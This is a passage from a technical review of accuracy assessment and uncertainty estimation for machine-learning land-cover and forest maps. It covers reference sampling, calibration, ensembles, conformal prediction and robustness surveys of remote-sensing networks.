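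Statisticians reply that an analyst can estimate accuracy separately for any subregion with enough points in it. This works for a few large regions, but many small ones require too many points. A district with a tenth of the example's area would contain about ten of the 100 points in mapped clearings, and separate figures for 50 districts at the original precision would take about 30,000 points. Analysts can also interpolate between reference points to predict the chance that each pixel is right, but these predictions depend on a model. Tyukavina and colleagues would use them only as a supplement.

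The obvious alternative to a reference sample is the network's own uncertainty. Tyukavina and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shows where a classifier has trouble separating the classes in its training data, not where the map is wrong. Some evidence supports them. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tested common methods of estimating uncertainty on French crops and on forest types worldwide. The methods had limited success at finding misclassified pixels, but were much better at finding whole images that the network had labelled badly.

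The objection is therefore serious for climate modelling but much less so for a government that reports a national total. Metrologists also cannot simply supply the missing pixel values for land cover. Tyukavina and colleagues note that traceability to SI units does not carry over easily to a category such as "forest", and that scientists have not yet agreed on a substitute.

### When the reference labels are wrong

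The estimate that the map shows only 63% of the clearings depends on five of the 500 points. If interpreters mistook intact forest for cleared land at just 1 point in 100, they would produce about five such points. The true producer's accuracy could then be close to 100%, and the cleared area about 1,700 hectares.

Error rates well above 1% are plausible. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which expert interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases. In another, interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall, but 94% of the time on water and 46% on disturbed land, the class most like a clearing.

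Foody's calculations show how much errors in the reference labels matter for rare classes. If a class covers 0.5% of a region and the reference labels are right 80% of the time, interpreters will correctly label four-fifths of the class's area but wrongly assign the class to a fifth of everything else. The class will then appear to cover 20.3% of the region, about 40 times its true share. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody also warns that apparent accuracy can differ greatly from true accuracy when a class is rare or common, or when the reference data are imperfect.

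Errors in the reference data usually make a map look less accurate than it is if they are independent of the map's errors, because the interpreter's mistakes are counted against the map. If the map and the reference data share errors, the map looks more accurate than it is. In a simulation that Tyukavina and colleagues describe, researchers built maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%, and a flawed reference set for each map that repeated some of its errors. With each reference set, the map whose errors it repeated scored highest, even when another map was up to 13 percentage points more accurate. Shared errors are an obvious risk for a network if the same team labels the training data and the reference points.

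Adding reference points does not correct for errors in their labels. Suppose a two-class map is 90% accurate and the label errors are independent of the map's errors. With 10,000 reference points that are 95% correctly labeled, the expected score is 86%, and the typical error of the estimate is about 4 percentage points, nearly all of it bias. With 100 points that are 99% correctly labeled, the typical error is about 3.2 points. Networks can sometimes learn well from noisy training labels, but errors in the reference labels still bias the estimate of their accuracy.

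Statisticians recommend having several interpreters label every point independently, then discuss the disagreements until they reach a consensus. When that takes too much work, they suggest labeling only a random part of the sample more than once and including the disagreement in the interval. In the clearing example, the second look should include some of the other 495 points as well as the five surprising ones, because interpreters may have overlooked clearings there too.

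This reply seems sound for classes that careful people can recognise, such as water or a fresh clear-cut. It is weaker for classes like degraded forest, where experts may disagree however long they look.

### What the points cost

Tyukavina and colleagues say at least 30% of a mapping budget should go to accuracy assessment, because it can take a lot of work. In one of their examples, 30 regional experts interpreted 21,752 sites for a global land cover map. Each site was divided into 100 small squares, for a total of nearly 2.2 million.

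The number of reference points needed depends much less on the size of the map than people tend to expect. Olofsson and colleagues calculate that, for a hypothetical region of 10 million pixels, 641 points would estimate overall accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. A region a thousand times larger would need practically the same number if the map were equally accurate in each class. Separate figures for many regions or rare classes require more points. Analysts can use the same points to estimate both accuracy and area, and to compare rival maps.

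Accuracy assessments are harder to fund for maps that change often. Dynamic World, a global land cover product, classifies each new satellite image separately. Tyukavina and colleagues advise caution with it, partly because nobody has assessed the quality of its seasonal and annual changes. They say a lack of dedicated funding is a major obstacle to keeping assessments up to date, and they expect the problem to grow as AI makes maps quicker to produce.

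### Using a map to stretch a small sample

A map can make an area estimate from a small sample more precise, even when the map is too inaccurate for estimating area by counting pixels. In the clearing example, 600 simple random points would give an interval of about ±1,290 hectares without a map. Using the map to decide where to sample narrowed the interval to ±870 hectares. Matching that precision without the map would take about 1,330 points. A worse map would have given a wider interval without biasing the estimate.

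Regression estimators take more from the map. They suit cases where both the map and the reference data give an amount, such as the percentage of each 5-kilometre block that lost its trees:

estimate = reference average in the sample + slope × (map average everywhere − map average in the sample)

Suppose the sampled blocks average 5% loss in the reference data and 4% on the map, while the map's average for the whole region is 3.5%. The sample happened to include blocks with slightly more loss than average. If the reference value rises by 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point on the map, the corrected estimate for the region is 5 + 1.2 × (3.5 − 4), or 4.4%.

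In a 2021 study that Tyukavina and colleagues describe, Pickering and colleagues combined 30-metre maps with a sample of blocks that they classified from 4-metre imagery. In Peru, where they estimated tree cover loss, using the maps reduced the standard error from 9.1% to 5.1%. In Pakistan's Punjab province, where they estimated the area of wheat, it fell from 9.0% to 3.6%. Without the maps, the same precision would have required about three times as many blocks in Peru and six times as many in Punjab.

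A better network makes the estimate more precise. In a simple random sample, the regression estimator multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the map and the reference data. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the standard error to 44% of what it would be without the map, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. The estimate's validity does not depend on the model being right, although the regression estimator has a slight bias in small samples. Setting the slope to 1 removes that bias but usually increases the standard error.

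Prediction-powered inference, a method from machine-learning research, uses the same arithmetic for averages. It averages the model's predictions over all the data and adds the average error on a random labelled sample. The clearing estimate likewise adds a net correction of 680 hectares from the sample to the 2,000 hectares on the map. The reference points must not be used for training, because the network would fit them unusually closely and the correction would be too small.

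Two developments from 2025 extend these methods. Tyukavina and colleagues give new equations that cover every one-stage sampling design in use for global land cover maps, including those with sampled units of different sizes. Lu and colleagues, whom Rey and colleagues cite, examined the bias that maps introduce when researchers use them to estimate regression coefficients. For example, if a new road raises the cleared share of nearby land from 1% to 5%, and the clearing map's error rates are the same near the road as elsewhere, the map will show a rise of about 2.5 percentage points instead of 4. A larger map with the same error rates would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. A random sample of reference points on both sides of the comparison would let the researcher estimate the shortfall and correct for it.

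## The machine-learning view: stated confidence must match the error rate

Reference points cover a tiny share of any map, so a sample cannot provide an uncertainty estimate for every pixel. Machine-learning researchers want the network to output one, either as a confidence with each label or as a spread with each estimated quantity. They call a network reliable if these numbers match its errors. If a network labels 1,000 pixels as forest with 80% confidence, about 800 of them should be forest.

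Gawlikowski and colleagues, whose survey is largely the work of Earth-observation researchers, gave four reasons in 2021 why people made little use of neural networks where mistakes are dangerous or expensive:

- People cannot follow how a network reaches its output, so they find it hard to trust.
- Networks cannot tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a distribution shift can harm them badly.
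- Their uncertainty estimates are unreliable, and they are often overconfident.
- Deliberate changes to the input can sabotage them.

A user with a dependable uncertainty estimate could ignore doubtful predictions or pass them to an expert. That would help with unfamiliar inputs and overconfidence, but less with opacity, because a network can have accurate confidence scores and still be a black box.

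### Where the uncertainty comes from

The survey traces the uncertainty in a prediction to five sources. In a map of forest height, they might look like this:

- **Variability in the real world.** The network learned from images of a wet summer and runs on images of a dry one.
- **Errors in measurement.** The pixel is too coarse to separate a tree from the road beside it, or a field crew wrote down the wrong height.
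- **Errors in the network's structure.** The network has too few or too many layers for the task. Deeper networks also tend to put too much probability on their top class.
- **Errors in training.** The training data contain few tall forests, or a different random start would have led to different weights.
- **Unknown data.** The network receives an image of the open sea and returns a tree height.

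Gawlikowski and colleagues count only measurement errors as data uncertainty and the rest as model uncertainty, though in practice nobody can collect enough examples to remove the latter. They note that the world has millions of types of houses, and ask how a detector should distinguish an unusual house from an out-of-distribution input.

They say Earth observation needs to detect such inputs. Experts who label images for a map of local climate zones, which describe the form of a city and its surroundings, may see only clear scenes, but the finished network will also receive scenes with snow or cloud. Another need is to combine sensors in a way that shows how much each one contributes to the uncertainty, so that a network can rely on radar when cloud spoils the optical image. Data assimilation also requires a probability distribution for each satellite estimate.

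### Why a raw confidence score is not enough

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in a class = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all classes

If the logits are 2 for forest and 0 for shrub, the confidence in forest is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The formula does not ensure that 88% of pixels with this confidence really are forest.

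The formula also cannot assign a probability to "none of these". Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained to separate cats from dogs that receives a picture of a bird. It will probably return a higher probability for "cat" than for "dog", because some of the bird's features fit a dog even less well than a cat.

Inputs far from the training data can make this worse. Most networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values unchanged, so the gap between the logits can keep growing as the input becomes more extreme. A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. A bright cloud that the cloud mask misses may be such an input.

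### Calibration and how to measure it

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence equals the share of its predictions that prove right. To check this, a researcher runs the network on labelled data that it did not train on, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here is an example with 1,000 pixels:

| Confidence bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
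| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90–100% | 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions against the average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, as in the top two rows, and points above it mean underconfidence.

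The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of pixels in each bin:

ECE = 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 percentage points

A map can have a low ECE and still not be useful. In the region from the clearing example, where 97.3% of the land is uncleared, a program could label every pixel "uncleared" with 97.3% confidence. Its ECE would be zero, but it would never find a clearing. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. The Brier score, for instance, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the true outcome, so a program scores better both by separating the classes and by stating confidence that matches its accuracy.

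Averaging can also hide regional failures. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels in Finland and 1,000 in Ghana, all with 80% confidence, and gets 950 right in Finland and 650 in Ghana. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so the ECE is again zero, although the confidence is too low in Finland and too high in Ghana. Gawlikowski and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, noting that the measures describe a whole test set while a user wants to know about one decision.

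The ordinary ECE also checks only the probability of the top class. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide for makers of large maps, point out that this is not enough for estimating area by adding up class probabilities. If a network gives every pixel a 3% chance of being rice, those probabilities add up to 3% of the mapped area, so they need to be accurate even where rice is not the top class.

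For quantities such as tree height, the equivalent check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, as in the stored-water experiment. Sialelli and colleagues also recommend dividing each error by its stated standard deviation. The results should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 1.5, errors are typically 50% larger than the stated standard deviations.

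### Four ways to get an uncertainty out of a network

**Single networks** produce a prediction and an uncertainty in one pass. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, trained networks of this type to estimate building height, canopy height and biomass. One version gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. Nobody can label the right standard deviation, so the network learns it through the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Leaving out a constant, the penalty for one pixel is:

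loss = ln(spread) + error² ÷ (2 × spread²)

If the error is 3 m, the penalty is 4.5 for a stated spread of 1 m, 1.6 for 3 m and 2.25 for 9 m. The penalty is lowest when the spread equals the error. Over many similar pixels, the network therefore learns to output the typical size of its errors on that kind of pixel.

Their other version predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for every metre by which the true height exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for every metre by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when about nine in ten true heights fall below the prediction. The interval can be lopsided, for example 14 to 23 m around a median of 20 m, which suits the skewed errors of tall forests better than a symmetrical spread.

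Both versions capture only data uncertainty. Yadav and colleagues argue that this is the dominant problem when estimating quantities from satellite data, because of haze, mixed pixels and sensors that stop responding to very tall or dense vegetation. That may be true within one country, but for canopy height and biomass they trained and tested on Finnish forests, where model uncertainty should be small. The spread that a network learned in Finland would not necessarily grow for an image of a rainforest.

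Evidential networks are also meant to handle unfamiliar inputs, still in one pass. They output an amount of evidence for each class, which defines a distribution over possible class probabilities. In the common design, the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. With two classes and no evidence, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (0 + 2), or 100%. With 50 units of evidence for each class, it is 2 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 2%. An ordinary softmax would return 50% for each class in both cases. According to *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2023), a survey of these methods, the networks are meant to fall back on a prior belief when the data are unfamiliar.

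The separation is less clean in practice. Training usually penalises evidence for more than one class at a time, so a pixel that is half forest and half shrub may also end up with little evidence. Gawlikowski and colleagues conclude that such networks learn whether they can predict with certainty, without distinguishing data from model uncertainty. Some related designs need out-of-distribution examples for training, and nobody knows in advance what those will be for a global map. Any single network is sensitive to its design and training run.

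A **deep ensemble** is a set of networks with the same design, trained from different random starts, whose predictions are compared. If each network also outputs its own variance, an engineer can use the law of total variance to add the data and model parts of the variance, as Gou and colleagues did for snow and stored water.

Suppose five networks estimate the height of a forest at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m, and each gives a spread of 3 m. The data part of the variance is 3² = 9, the model part is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2, and the total spread is √11, or about 3.3 m.

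In an unfamiliar forest, the five networks might return 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 m. The mean is still 20 m, but the model part of the variance is now 72 m² and the total standard deviation is 9 m. A single network that happened to return 20 ± 3 m would not have shown this added uncertainty.

For class labels, entropy takes the place of variance and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, from 0 bits for a certain label to 1 bit for an even split between two. If one network gives forest a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement and count as model uncertainty. If both had returned 50%, model uncertainty would be zero.

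Gawlikowski and colleagues report that ensembles did well in most comparisons. In one large test with shifted data, an ensemble of just five networks was more robust than the other methods. Different random starts and shuffled data made the networks vary enough, while training each network on a different resampled dataset made the uncertainty estimates worse.

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as the snow networks seemed to do over thick cloud. Sialelli and colleagues expect this wherever the training data have regional biases. Variants in which the members share most of their weights reduce the computation to about 1.2 times that of one network, but they do not solve this problem.

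**Bayesian networks** replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights from the updated distribution, runs the network with each set and looks at how much the results vary. Nobody can compute the updated distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it in one of three ways:

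- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, such as the normal, and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the true one.
- Sampling draws sets of weights step by step. The most respected version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, must process the entire training set at every step, which is too slow for very large datasets.
- The Laplace approximation takes a finished network and fits a normal distribution around its weights. Applying it to the last layer alone already reduces overconfidence.

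Monte Carlo dropout is a popular shortcut for estimating model uncertainty. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step to prevent overfitting. If an engineer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same image 50 times, the results will differ, and their spread serves as the estimate. This takes almost no extra programming. However, all 50 results come from near one set of weights, whereas an ensemble compares separately trained networks. Sialelli and colleagues say the method systematically underestimates uncertainty for this reason.

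**Test-time augmentation** runs the same network on several altered versions of an image and measures how much the answers differ. An engineer might turn an image to four orientations, with and without a mirror flip, to make eight versions. The method needs no retraining, and researchers have used it mostly on medical images. The altered images must be ones that could occur. A field has no natural "up", but flipping a European scene from north to south makes the midday shadows fall the wrong way. Gawlikowski and colleagues warn that the method can turn correct predictions into wrong ones, and that nobody knows how many versions are enough. A network will also look certain if it gives all eight versions the same wrong label.

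| Method | Networks to train | Runs per prediction | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 1 | 1 | Depends on one design and one training run |
| Deep ensemble | Several | Several | Members share the errors in their training data |
| Bayesian network | 1 | Several | Relies on an approximation, often around one solution |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | Several | Only covers the changes that the engineer chose |

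The number of runs matters at global scale, because ten runs over every 10-metre land pixel require nearly 15 trillion predictions. Sialelli and colleagues describe a global canopy-height map made this way, with an ensemble of ten models. Computation is an even bigger obstacle on board a satellite. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of networks on reprogrammable chips, found only one study that estimated uncertainty, and it used Monte Carlo dropout.

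The per-pixel uncertainties from all four families are also not enough to calculate the uncertainty of a regional average, which depends on how the errors in different pixels are correlated. Suppose a district has 10,000 forest pixels, each with a correctly stated height spread of 3 m. If the errors were independent, the average height would have a spread of 3 m ÷ √10,000, or 3 cm. But errors in neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.1, the spread of the average is about 95 cm, some thirty times as large.

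### Temperature scaling

Engineers can also correct a network's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%. A temperature of 2 changes the logits to 1 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 73%, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%. The logits stay in the same order, so the map's labels and accuracy don't change.

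The engineer chooses the temperature by running the network on labelled data kept out of training and picking the value that gives the lowest classification loss. If only 73% of the pixels with logits of 2 and 0 are forest, a temperature of 2 lowers their stated confidence to 73%. For networks that predict quantities, a similar method multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same factor.

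A single temperature can correct general overconfidence, but not a network that is overconfident about crops and underconfident about water. It also works only on data similar to the data used to choose it. If the engineer chose a temperature of 2 using French reference data, the map can still give pixels in Ghana a 73% probability of being forest when only 55% of them are.

Recalibrated confidence can also be hard to interpret. Gawlikowski and colleagues imagine a classifier that assigns every test sample to class A with 100% confidence, although half belong to class B. Recalibration might lower the confidence to 50%, which would match the classifier's accuracy. But this does not mean that the samples are inherently ambiguous, because a better classifier might separate them perfectly.

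### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed coverage. It works with any model, and it does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other. Split conformal prediction, the cheapest version, takes a few steps. Here it gives a forest height map 90% coverage:

1. Train the network on one part of the reference data and keep 99 other plots aside for calibration.
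2. Predict the height of each calibration plot and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 5 m.
5. Add and subtract 5 m from every new prediction, so that an estimate of 20 m becomes 15 to 25 m.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new plot's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. If the new plot is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error and the interval contains the true height.

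The extra 1 in step 4 counts the new plot, and it matters when there are few calibration plots. With nine plots, the half-width must be the largest error. With eight, it would have to be the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

A fixed width of 5 m either way is too wide for shrubs and probably too narrow for the tallest trees. Conformalised quantile regression instead starts from a network that predicts percentiles, so difficult pixels already have wider intervals. The calibration plots then determine how much to widen or narrow all the intervals. If the network's interval is 15 to 24 m and the calibration step adds 1.2 m on each side, the final interval is 13.8 to 25.2 m.

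For land cover, the result is a set of labels. The error score of a calibration pixel is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true class. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A pixel with probabilities of 0.60 for forest, 0.30 for shrub and 0.10 for grass would be labelled "forest or shrub".

The 90% is an average over all predictions. Intervals that cover 95% of true heights on three quarters of the land and 75% on the rest meet the guarantee, but anyone working in the remaining quarter gets less coverage than stated. Calibrating separately for each class or region, called Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this where every group has enough reference data of its own.

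### Why clustered data break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration plots and the new plot must not change their joint probability distribution. Only chance may decide which plot is the new one. Reference data for satellite maps often fail this condition because field crews measure many plots in a few accessible places.

Suppose the 99 calibration plots lie in three forests, 33 in each, and that errors within a forest are practically identical because the network misjudges all its trees in the same way. The plots then provide only three independent pieces of information, and the 90th smallest error is the error in the worst of the three forests. If the map covers a fourth forest of the same general kind, there is a one in four chance that its error is larger than in any of the other three. The real coverage in new forests is therefore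 75% instead of the nominal 90%.

Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, does not always cause the failure that Sialelli and colleagues attribute to it. If the calibration plots are a simple random sample of the mapped area, and the new pixel is also drawn at random from that area, only chance distinguishes them, and the guarantee holds however strongly neighbours resemble each other. Statisticians use the same reasoning to defend a random sample of reference points. The guarantee applies only to the average over the map, not to individual parts of it, and it fails as soon as someone uses the map's model in a new region or year.

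Researchers are working on methods that need weaker conditions. Localised conformal prediction, for example, gives more weight to calibration points near the new point, but Sialelli and colleagues consider its use on global maps an open problem.

### Uncertainty in published datasets

*Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2024) examines how often producers of satellite-based datasets report uncertainty. It covers 243 datasets in two catalogues of Google Earth Engine, a cloud platform for storing and processing satellite data. Of these, 89 were made with machine learning, and only 20 of the 89 (22.5%) came with uncertainty information. Only two of the 20 had even a partial check of whether the uncertainty was right.

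The true share may be lower, because "uncertainty" was one of the search terms for the main catalogue. But the catalogues date from November 2023, and a dataset outside them may be better documented.

Many of the 20 datasets concern forests and carbon, where uncertainty can affect payments. Under some carbon credit rules, owners receive credit for the lower end of an interval instead of the best estimate. If the best estimate is 100 tonnes and the interval runs from 80 to 120, the owner receives credit for 80. With an overconfident interval of 95 to 105, the owner would receive credit for 15 more tonnes, which may not exist.

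Singh and colleagues also wrote conformal prediction tools that run inside Earth Engine, so users need not download the imagery or retrain the model. They tried the method on three datasets:

| Dataset | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic World, global land cover | 90% | 89% | 2.5 of 9 classes per pixel |
| Canopy height in Africa | 95% | 95.15% | Interval 9.3 m wide |
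| Invasive trees in the Western Cape, South Africa | 90% | 92% | 1.5 classes per pixel |

The coverage is close to the target, but the land cover and invasive tree tests were easy. Singh and colleagues split the reference data for them at random, so the calibration and test data came from the same places. The canopy height test was harder because they assigned whole countries to training, calibration or testing, but the 95.15% is an average over all the test countries. The heights used as truth in that test were satellite laser measurements, which have their own errors.

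The sets and intervals show how uncertain some maps are. In the Dynamic World product, the sets must include two or three land-cover classes for the average pixel in order to contain the correct class 90% of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest sending fieldworkers to check pixels that may or may not contain invasive pines, and sending removal crews directly to pixels whose only label is "pine".

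### The verdict of 2021 and practice since

Gawlikowski and colleagues concluded in 2021 that practical use of these methods in critical applications was "still limited", for four reasons. Researchers had mostly tested the methods on small standard collections of photographs, and had no agreed protocol. They had no true uncertainties to compare the estimates with, and the methods did not explain why a prediction was uncertain. For Earth observation, Gawlikowski and colleagues found hundreds of papers on deep learning but relatively few on uncertainty. They kept the four reasons unchanged in the 2023 journal version.

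The tools have improved since then. Conformal prediction is now available where the data are stored, and mapmakers have a guide to checking calibration before they pay for a global run. There are also comparisons on satellite data, such as the one by Rey and colleagues on crops and forests.

Research practice has changed less, and Yadav and colleagues wrote in 2026 that studies of uncertainty for Earth-observation tasks "remain scarce". Sialelli and colleagues found that no available method combines low computational demands, scalability and good calibration. They advise choosing a method by its intended use. A rough ranking of pixels by uncertainty is enough to mask out the worst ones, but carbon accounting requires calibrated intervals, and estimating a national total requires the correlation between errors.

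Their guide uses two current global products as examples throughout. WorldCereal, which maps crops, includes a confidence layer, but its makers state that the layer does not reflect actual accuracy. ECHOSAT, which maps canopy height, has no uncertainty layer.

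## The trustworthy-AI view: robustness, security, explanation and responsibility

Suppose a network is trained to detect ships on a collection in which 90% of the images with water also show a ship. If the network answers "ship, 90% confident" whenever it detects water, it is perfectly calibrated on test images from the same collection. On images of a bay where only 10% show a ship, it will still answer "ship, 90% confident" and be wrong nine times out of ten.

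Writers on trustworthy AI therefore treat calibration as one requirement among several. A calibrated network can still rely on an irrelevant cue, as this one does, or fail when haze or a deliberate change alters the image. It can also work as intended and harm the people in the images, for example by showing a government which settlement to clear.

The ship network's problem in the new bay is poor calibration, as machine-learning researchers could point out, but somebody has to think of testing it on water without ships. Much of the value of the trustworthy-AI view is that it lists what to test for.

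### What the surveys count as requirements

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, cover five topics:

- **Adversarial attack:** someone alters an image so that a finished network misreads it.
- **Backdoor attack:** someone tampers with the training data, so that the network behaves normally except on images that contain a hidden trigger.
- **Federated learning:** several owners of data train one network together without sharing the data.
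- **Uncertainty:** researchers estimate how far to trust each decision.
- **Explainability:** researchers try to show how a network reaches its output.

In this scheme, calibration falls entirely under security. Xu and colleagues consider all five topics essential for a trustworthy system, but describe research on them in this field as still at an early stage.

Ghamisi and colleagues have a wider scope. They group attacks, uncertainty and explanation under security, and also cover unfair bias, privacy, ethical principles and benefit to society. Under ethical principles they discuss privacy, honesty, integrity, fairness, responsibility and sustainability, so two of their main headings recur as subheadings.

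Shi and Zhang (2021) come closest to an engineer's idea of reliability in *Artificial intelligence for reliable object recognition from remotely sensed data*, published in a Chinese surveying journal. Their framework covers finding what makes recognition unreliable, improving reliability, evaluating it and controlling the process. *Trustworthy remote sensing interpretation* (2024) instead traces unreliability to networks that learn from labels alone, and proposes combining them with geographic knowledge. For example, a rule that floodwater does not stand on steep slopes could reject some false flood pixels.

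*Ethical Framework to Assess and Quantify the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (Paolanti, Tiribelli and colleagues, 2024) turns general ethical guidelines into scores. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) measures only robustness.

| Source | Main worry | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
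| Xu and colleagues | Attackers, leaked data and opaque networks | Defences, private training data, uncertainty estimates, explanations |
| Ghamisi and colleagues | Harm to people and careless science | Fairness, security, privacy, ethical principles, social benefit |
| Shi and Zhang | Recognition that nobody can explain | Analysis of causes, improvement, evaluation, process control |
| *Trustworthy remote sensing interpretation* | Networks that learn from data alone | Geographic knowledge for pixels, land parcels and whole scenes |
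| Paolanti and colleagues | Unethical or misunderstood decisions | Scores for robustness, transparency, fairness, accessibility and sustainability |
| Mei and colleagues | Noisy or altered images | Tests under natural noise and deliberate alteration |

The lists use some of the same terms to mean different things. Paolanti and colleagues use "reliability" mainly to mean the quality and completeness of the data. They name it as one of four ethical risks but do not score it separately.

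### Three things called robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for three situations that need different tests. Natural corruption occurs when haze, thin cloud or sensor noise degrades an image of a kind of place the network was trained on. Distribution shift occurs when the place, season or sensor differs from those in the training data, even if the image is clean. Adversarial alteration occurs when someone changes the image or the scene itself to make the network fail.

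Natural corruption is the easiest to simulate. Mei and colleagues trained 23 classifiers on half of AID, a collection of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes such as airport, beach and farmland. They added four kinds of pixel noise, as well as rain, snow and fog, to the images at five strengths each. They tested 20 object detectors in the same way on DOTA, a dataset with 188,282 labelled objects.

Performance fell as the disturbances grew stronger. Random pixel noise hurt both the classifiers and the detectors most. Rain, snow and fog affected the detectors less. Among the classifiers, transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, were more robust than convolutional networks, but no family of detectors was clearly more robust than the others. Larger versions of the same network usually did better, and Mei and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the exceptions.

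The classifiers' ranking on clean images poorly predicted their ranking on noisy ones. DenseNet-169 came second on clean images but was not in the top five for any of the seven disturbances. The detectors' rankings were more consistent, with YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 in the top two places on clean images and under nearly every disturbance.

Satellites encounter only some of these disturbances. Falling rain and snow get between a drone and the ground, but an optical satellite sees the top of the cloud instead. Noise also depends on the sensor. Radar images contain speckle, which multiplies the signal, so speckle of 20% changes a pixel value of 100 by about 20 and a value of 10 by about 2. Noise in optical images is mostly added to the signal and doesn't grow in proportion to it. A network that passes the AID test might therefore still fail on radar. *REOBench* (2025) extends robustness tests to foundation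 models, which developers pretrain on large amounts of imagery.

Distribution shift is harder to simulate, because researchers can't turn an image of France into one of Ghana. Ghamisi and colleagues write that methods for adapting a network to new conditions help only to a limited extent. They also count shift as a source of data uncertainty, whereas Gawlikowski and colleagues count it as a source of model uncertainty. For a new region, model uncertainty makes more sense, because labelled examples from Ghana would help a network trained in France.

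An **adversarial alteration** is a worst-case change chosen by an opponent, and it can be too small for a person to notice. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a slight alteration to a hyperspectral image reduced the overall accuracy of a network's land-cover map to 35%.

A classifier that tolerates natural noise will not necessarily tolerate deliberate alterations. A small Swin Transformer was the best of Mei and colleagues' classifiers under simulated rain, snow and fog, but it did not come first against any of the deliberate alterations. The best-known defence is to include altered images in the training data. According to Xu and colleagues, this makes networks much more resistant but can significantly lower their accuracy on ordinary images. Ghamisi and colleagues add that it may protect only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

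Deliberate alteration matters more when someone could gain from the error. Few people would want to falsify a map of snow cover, but a landowner who receives carbon payments might want a cleared forest to look intact. A mapping agency could reasonably test every network on hazy images and new regions, and test for deliberate alteration only when the maps affect money, law enforcement or security.

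### What an explanation can reveal

An explanation might have revealed the ship network's flaw before anyone used it. The most common kind in remote sensing, feature attribution, scores each pixel by its influence on the output and displays the scores as a heat map. If the heat map for "ship" highlights the open water instead of the ship, the developer knows what to fix.

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. The software covers a square of the image, runs the network again and records how far the confidence falls. It then moves the square and repeats. The pixels that lower the confidence most when covered get the highest scores. A square of 50 by 50 pixels that moves 10 pixels at a time has 64 positions in an image of 120 by 120 pixels.

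In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) asked whether explanation methods developed mostly for ordinary photographs suit satellite and aerial images. In one of their examples, a network classified an image of farmland with 90% confidence, and the confidence rose to 99% when they covered part of the farmland with a black square. The remaining farmland was enough to recognise the class, and the black square was unlike anything in the training data. Occlusion would therefore score the covered farmland as evidence against "farmland".

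Other explanation methods fail in different ways. GradCAM builds its heat map from the last layers of the network, weighting each internal feature by its effect on the class score. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes where GradCAM highlighted only one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides this fixed total among the pixels. In an image with a large area of farmland and a small area of city, the highest pixel scores were 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for city, although the network was about equally sure of both. The farmland looks unimportant only because its total is spread over more pixels.

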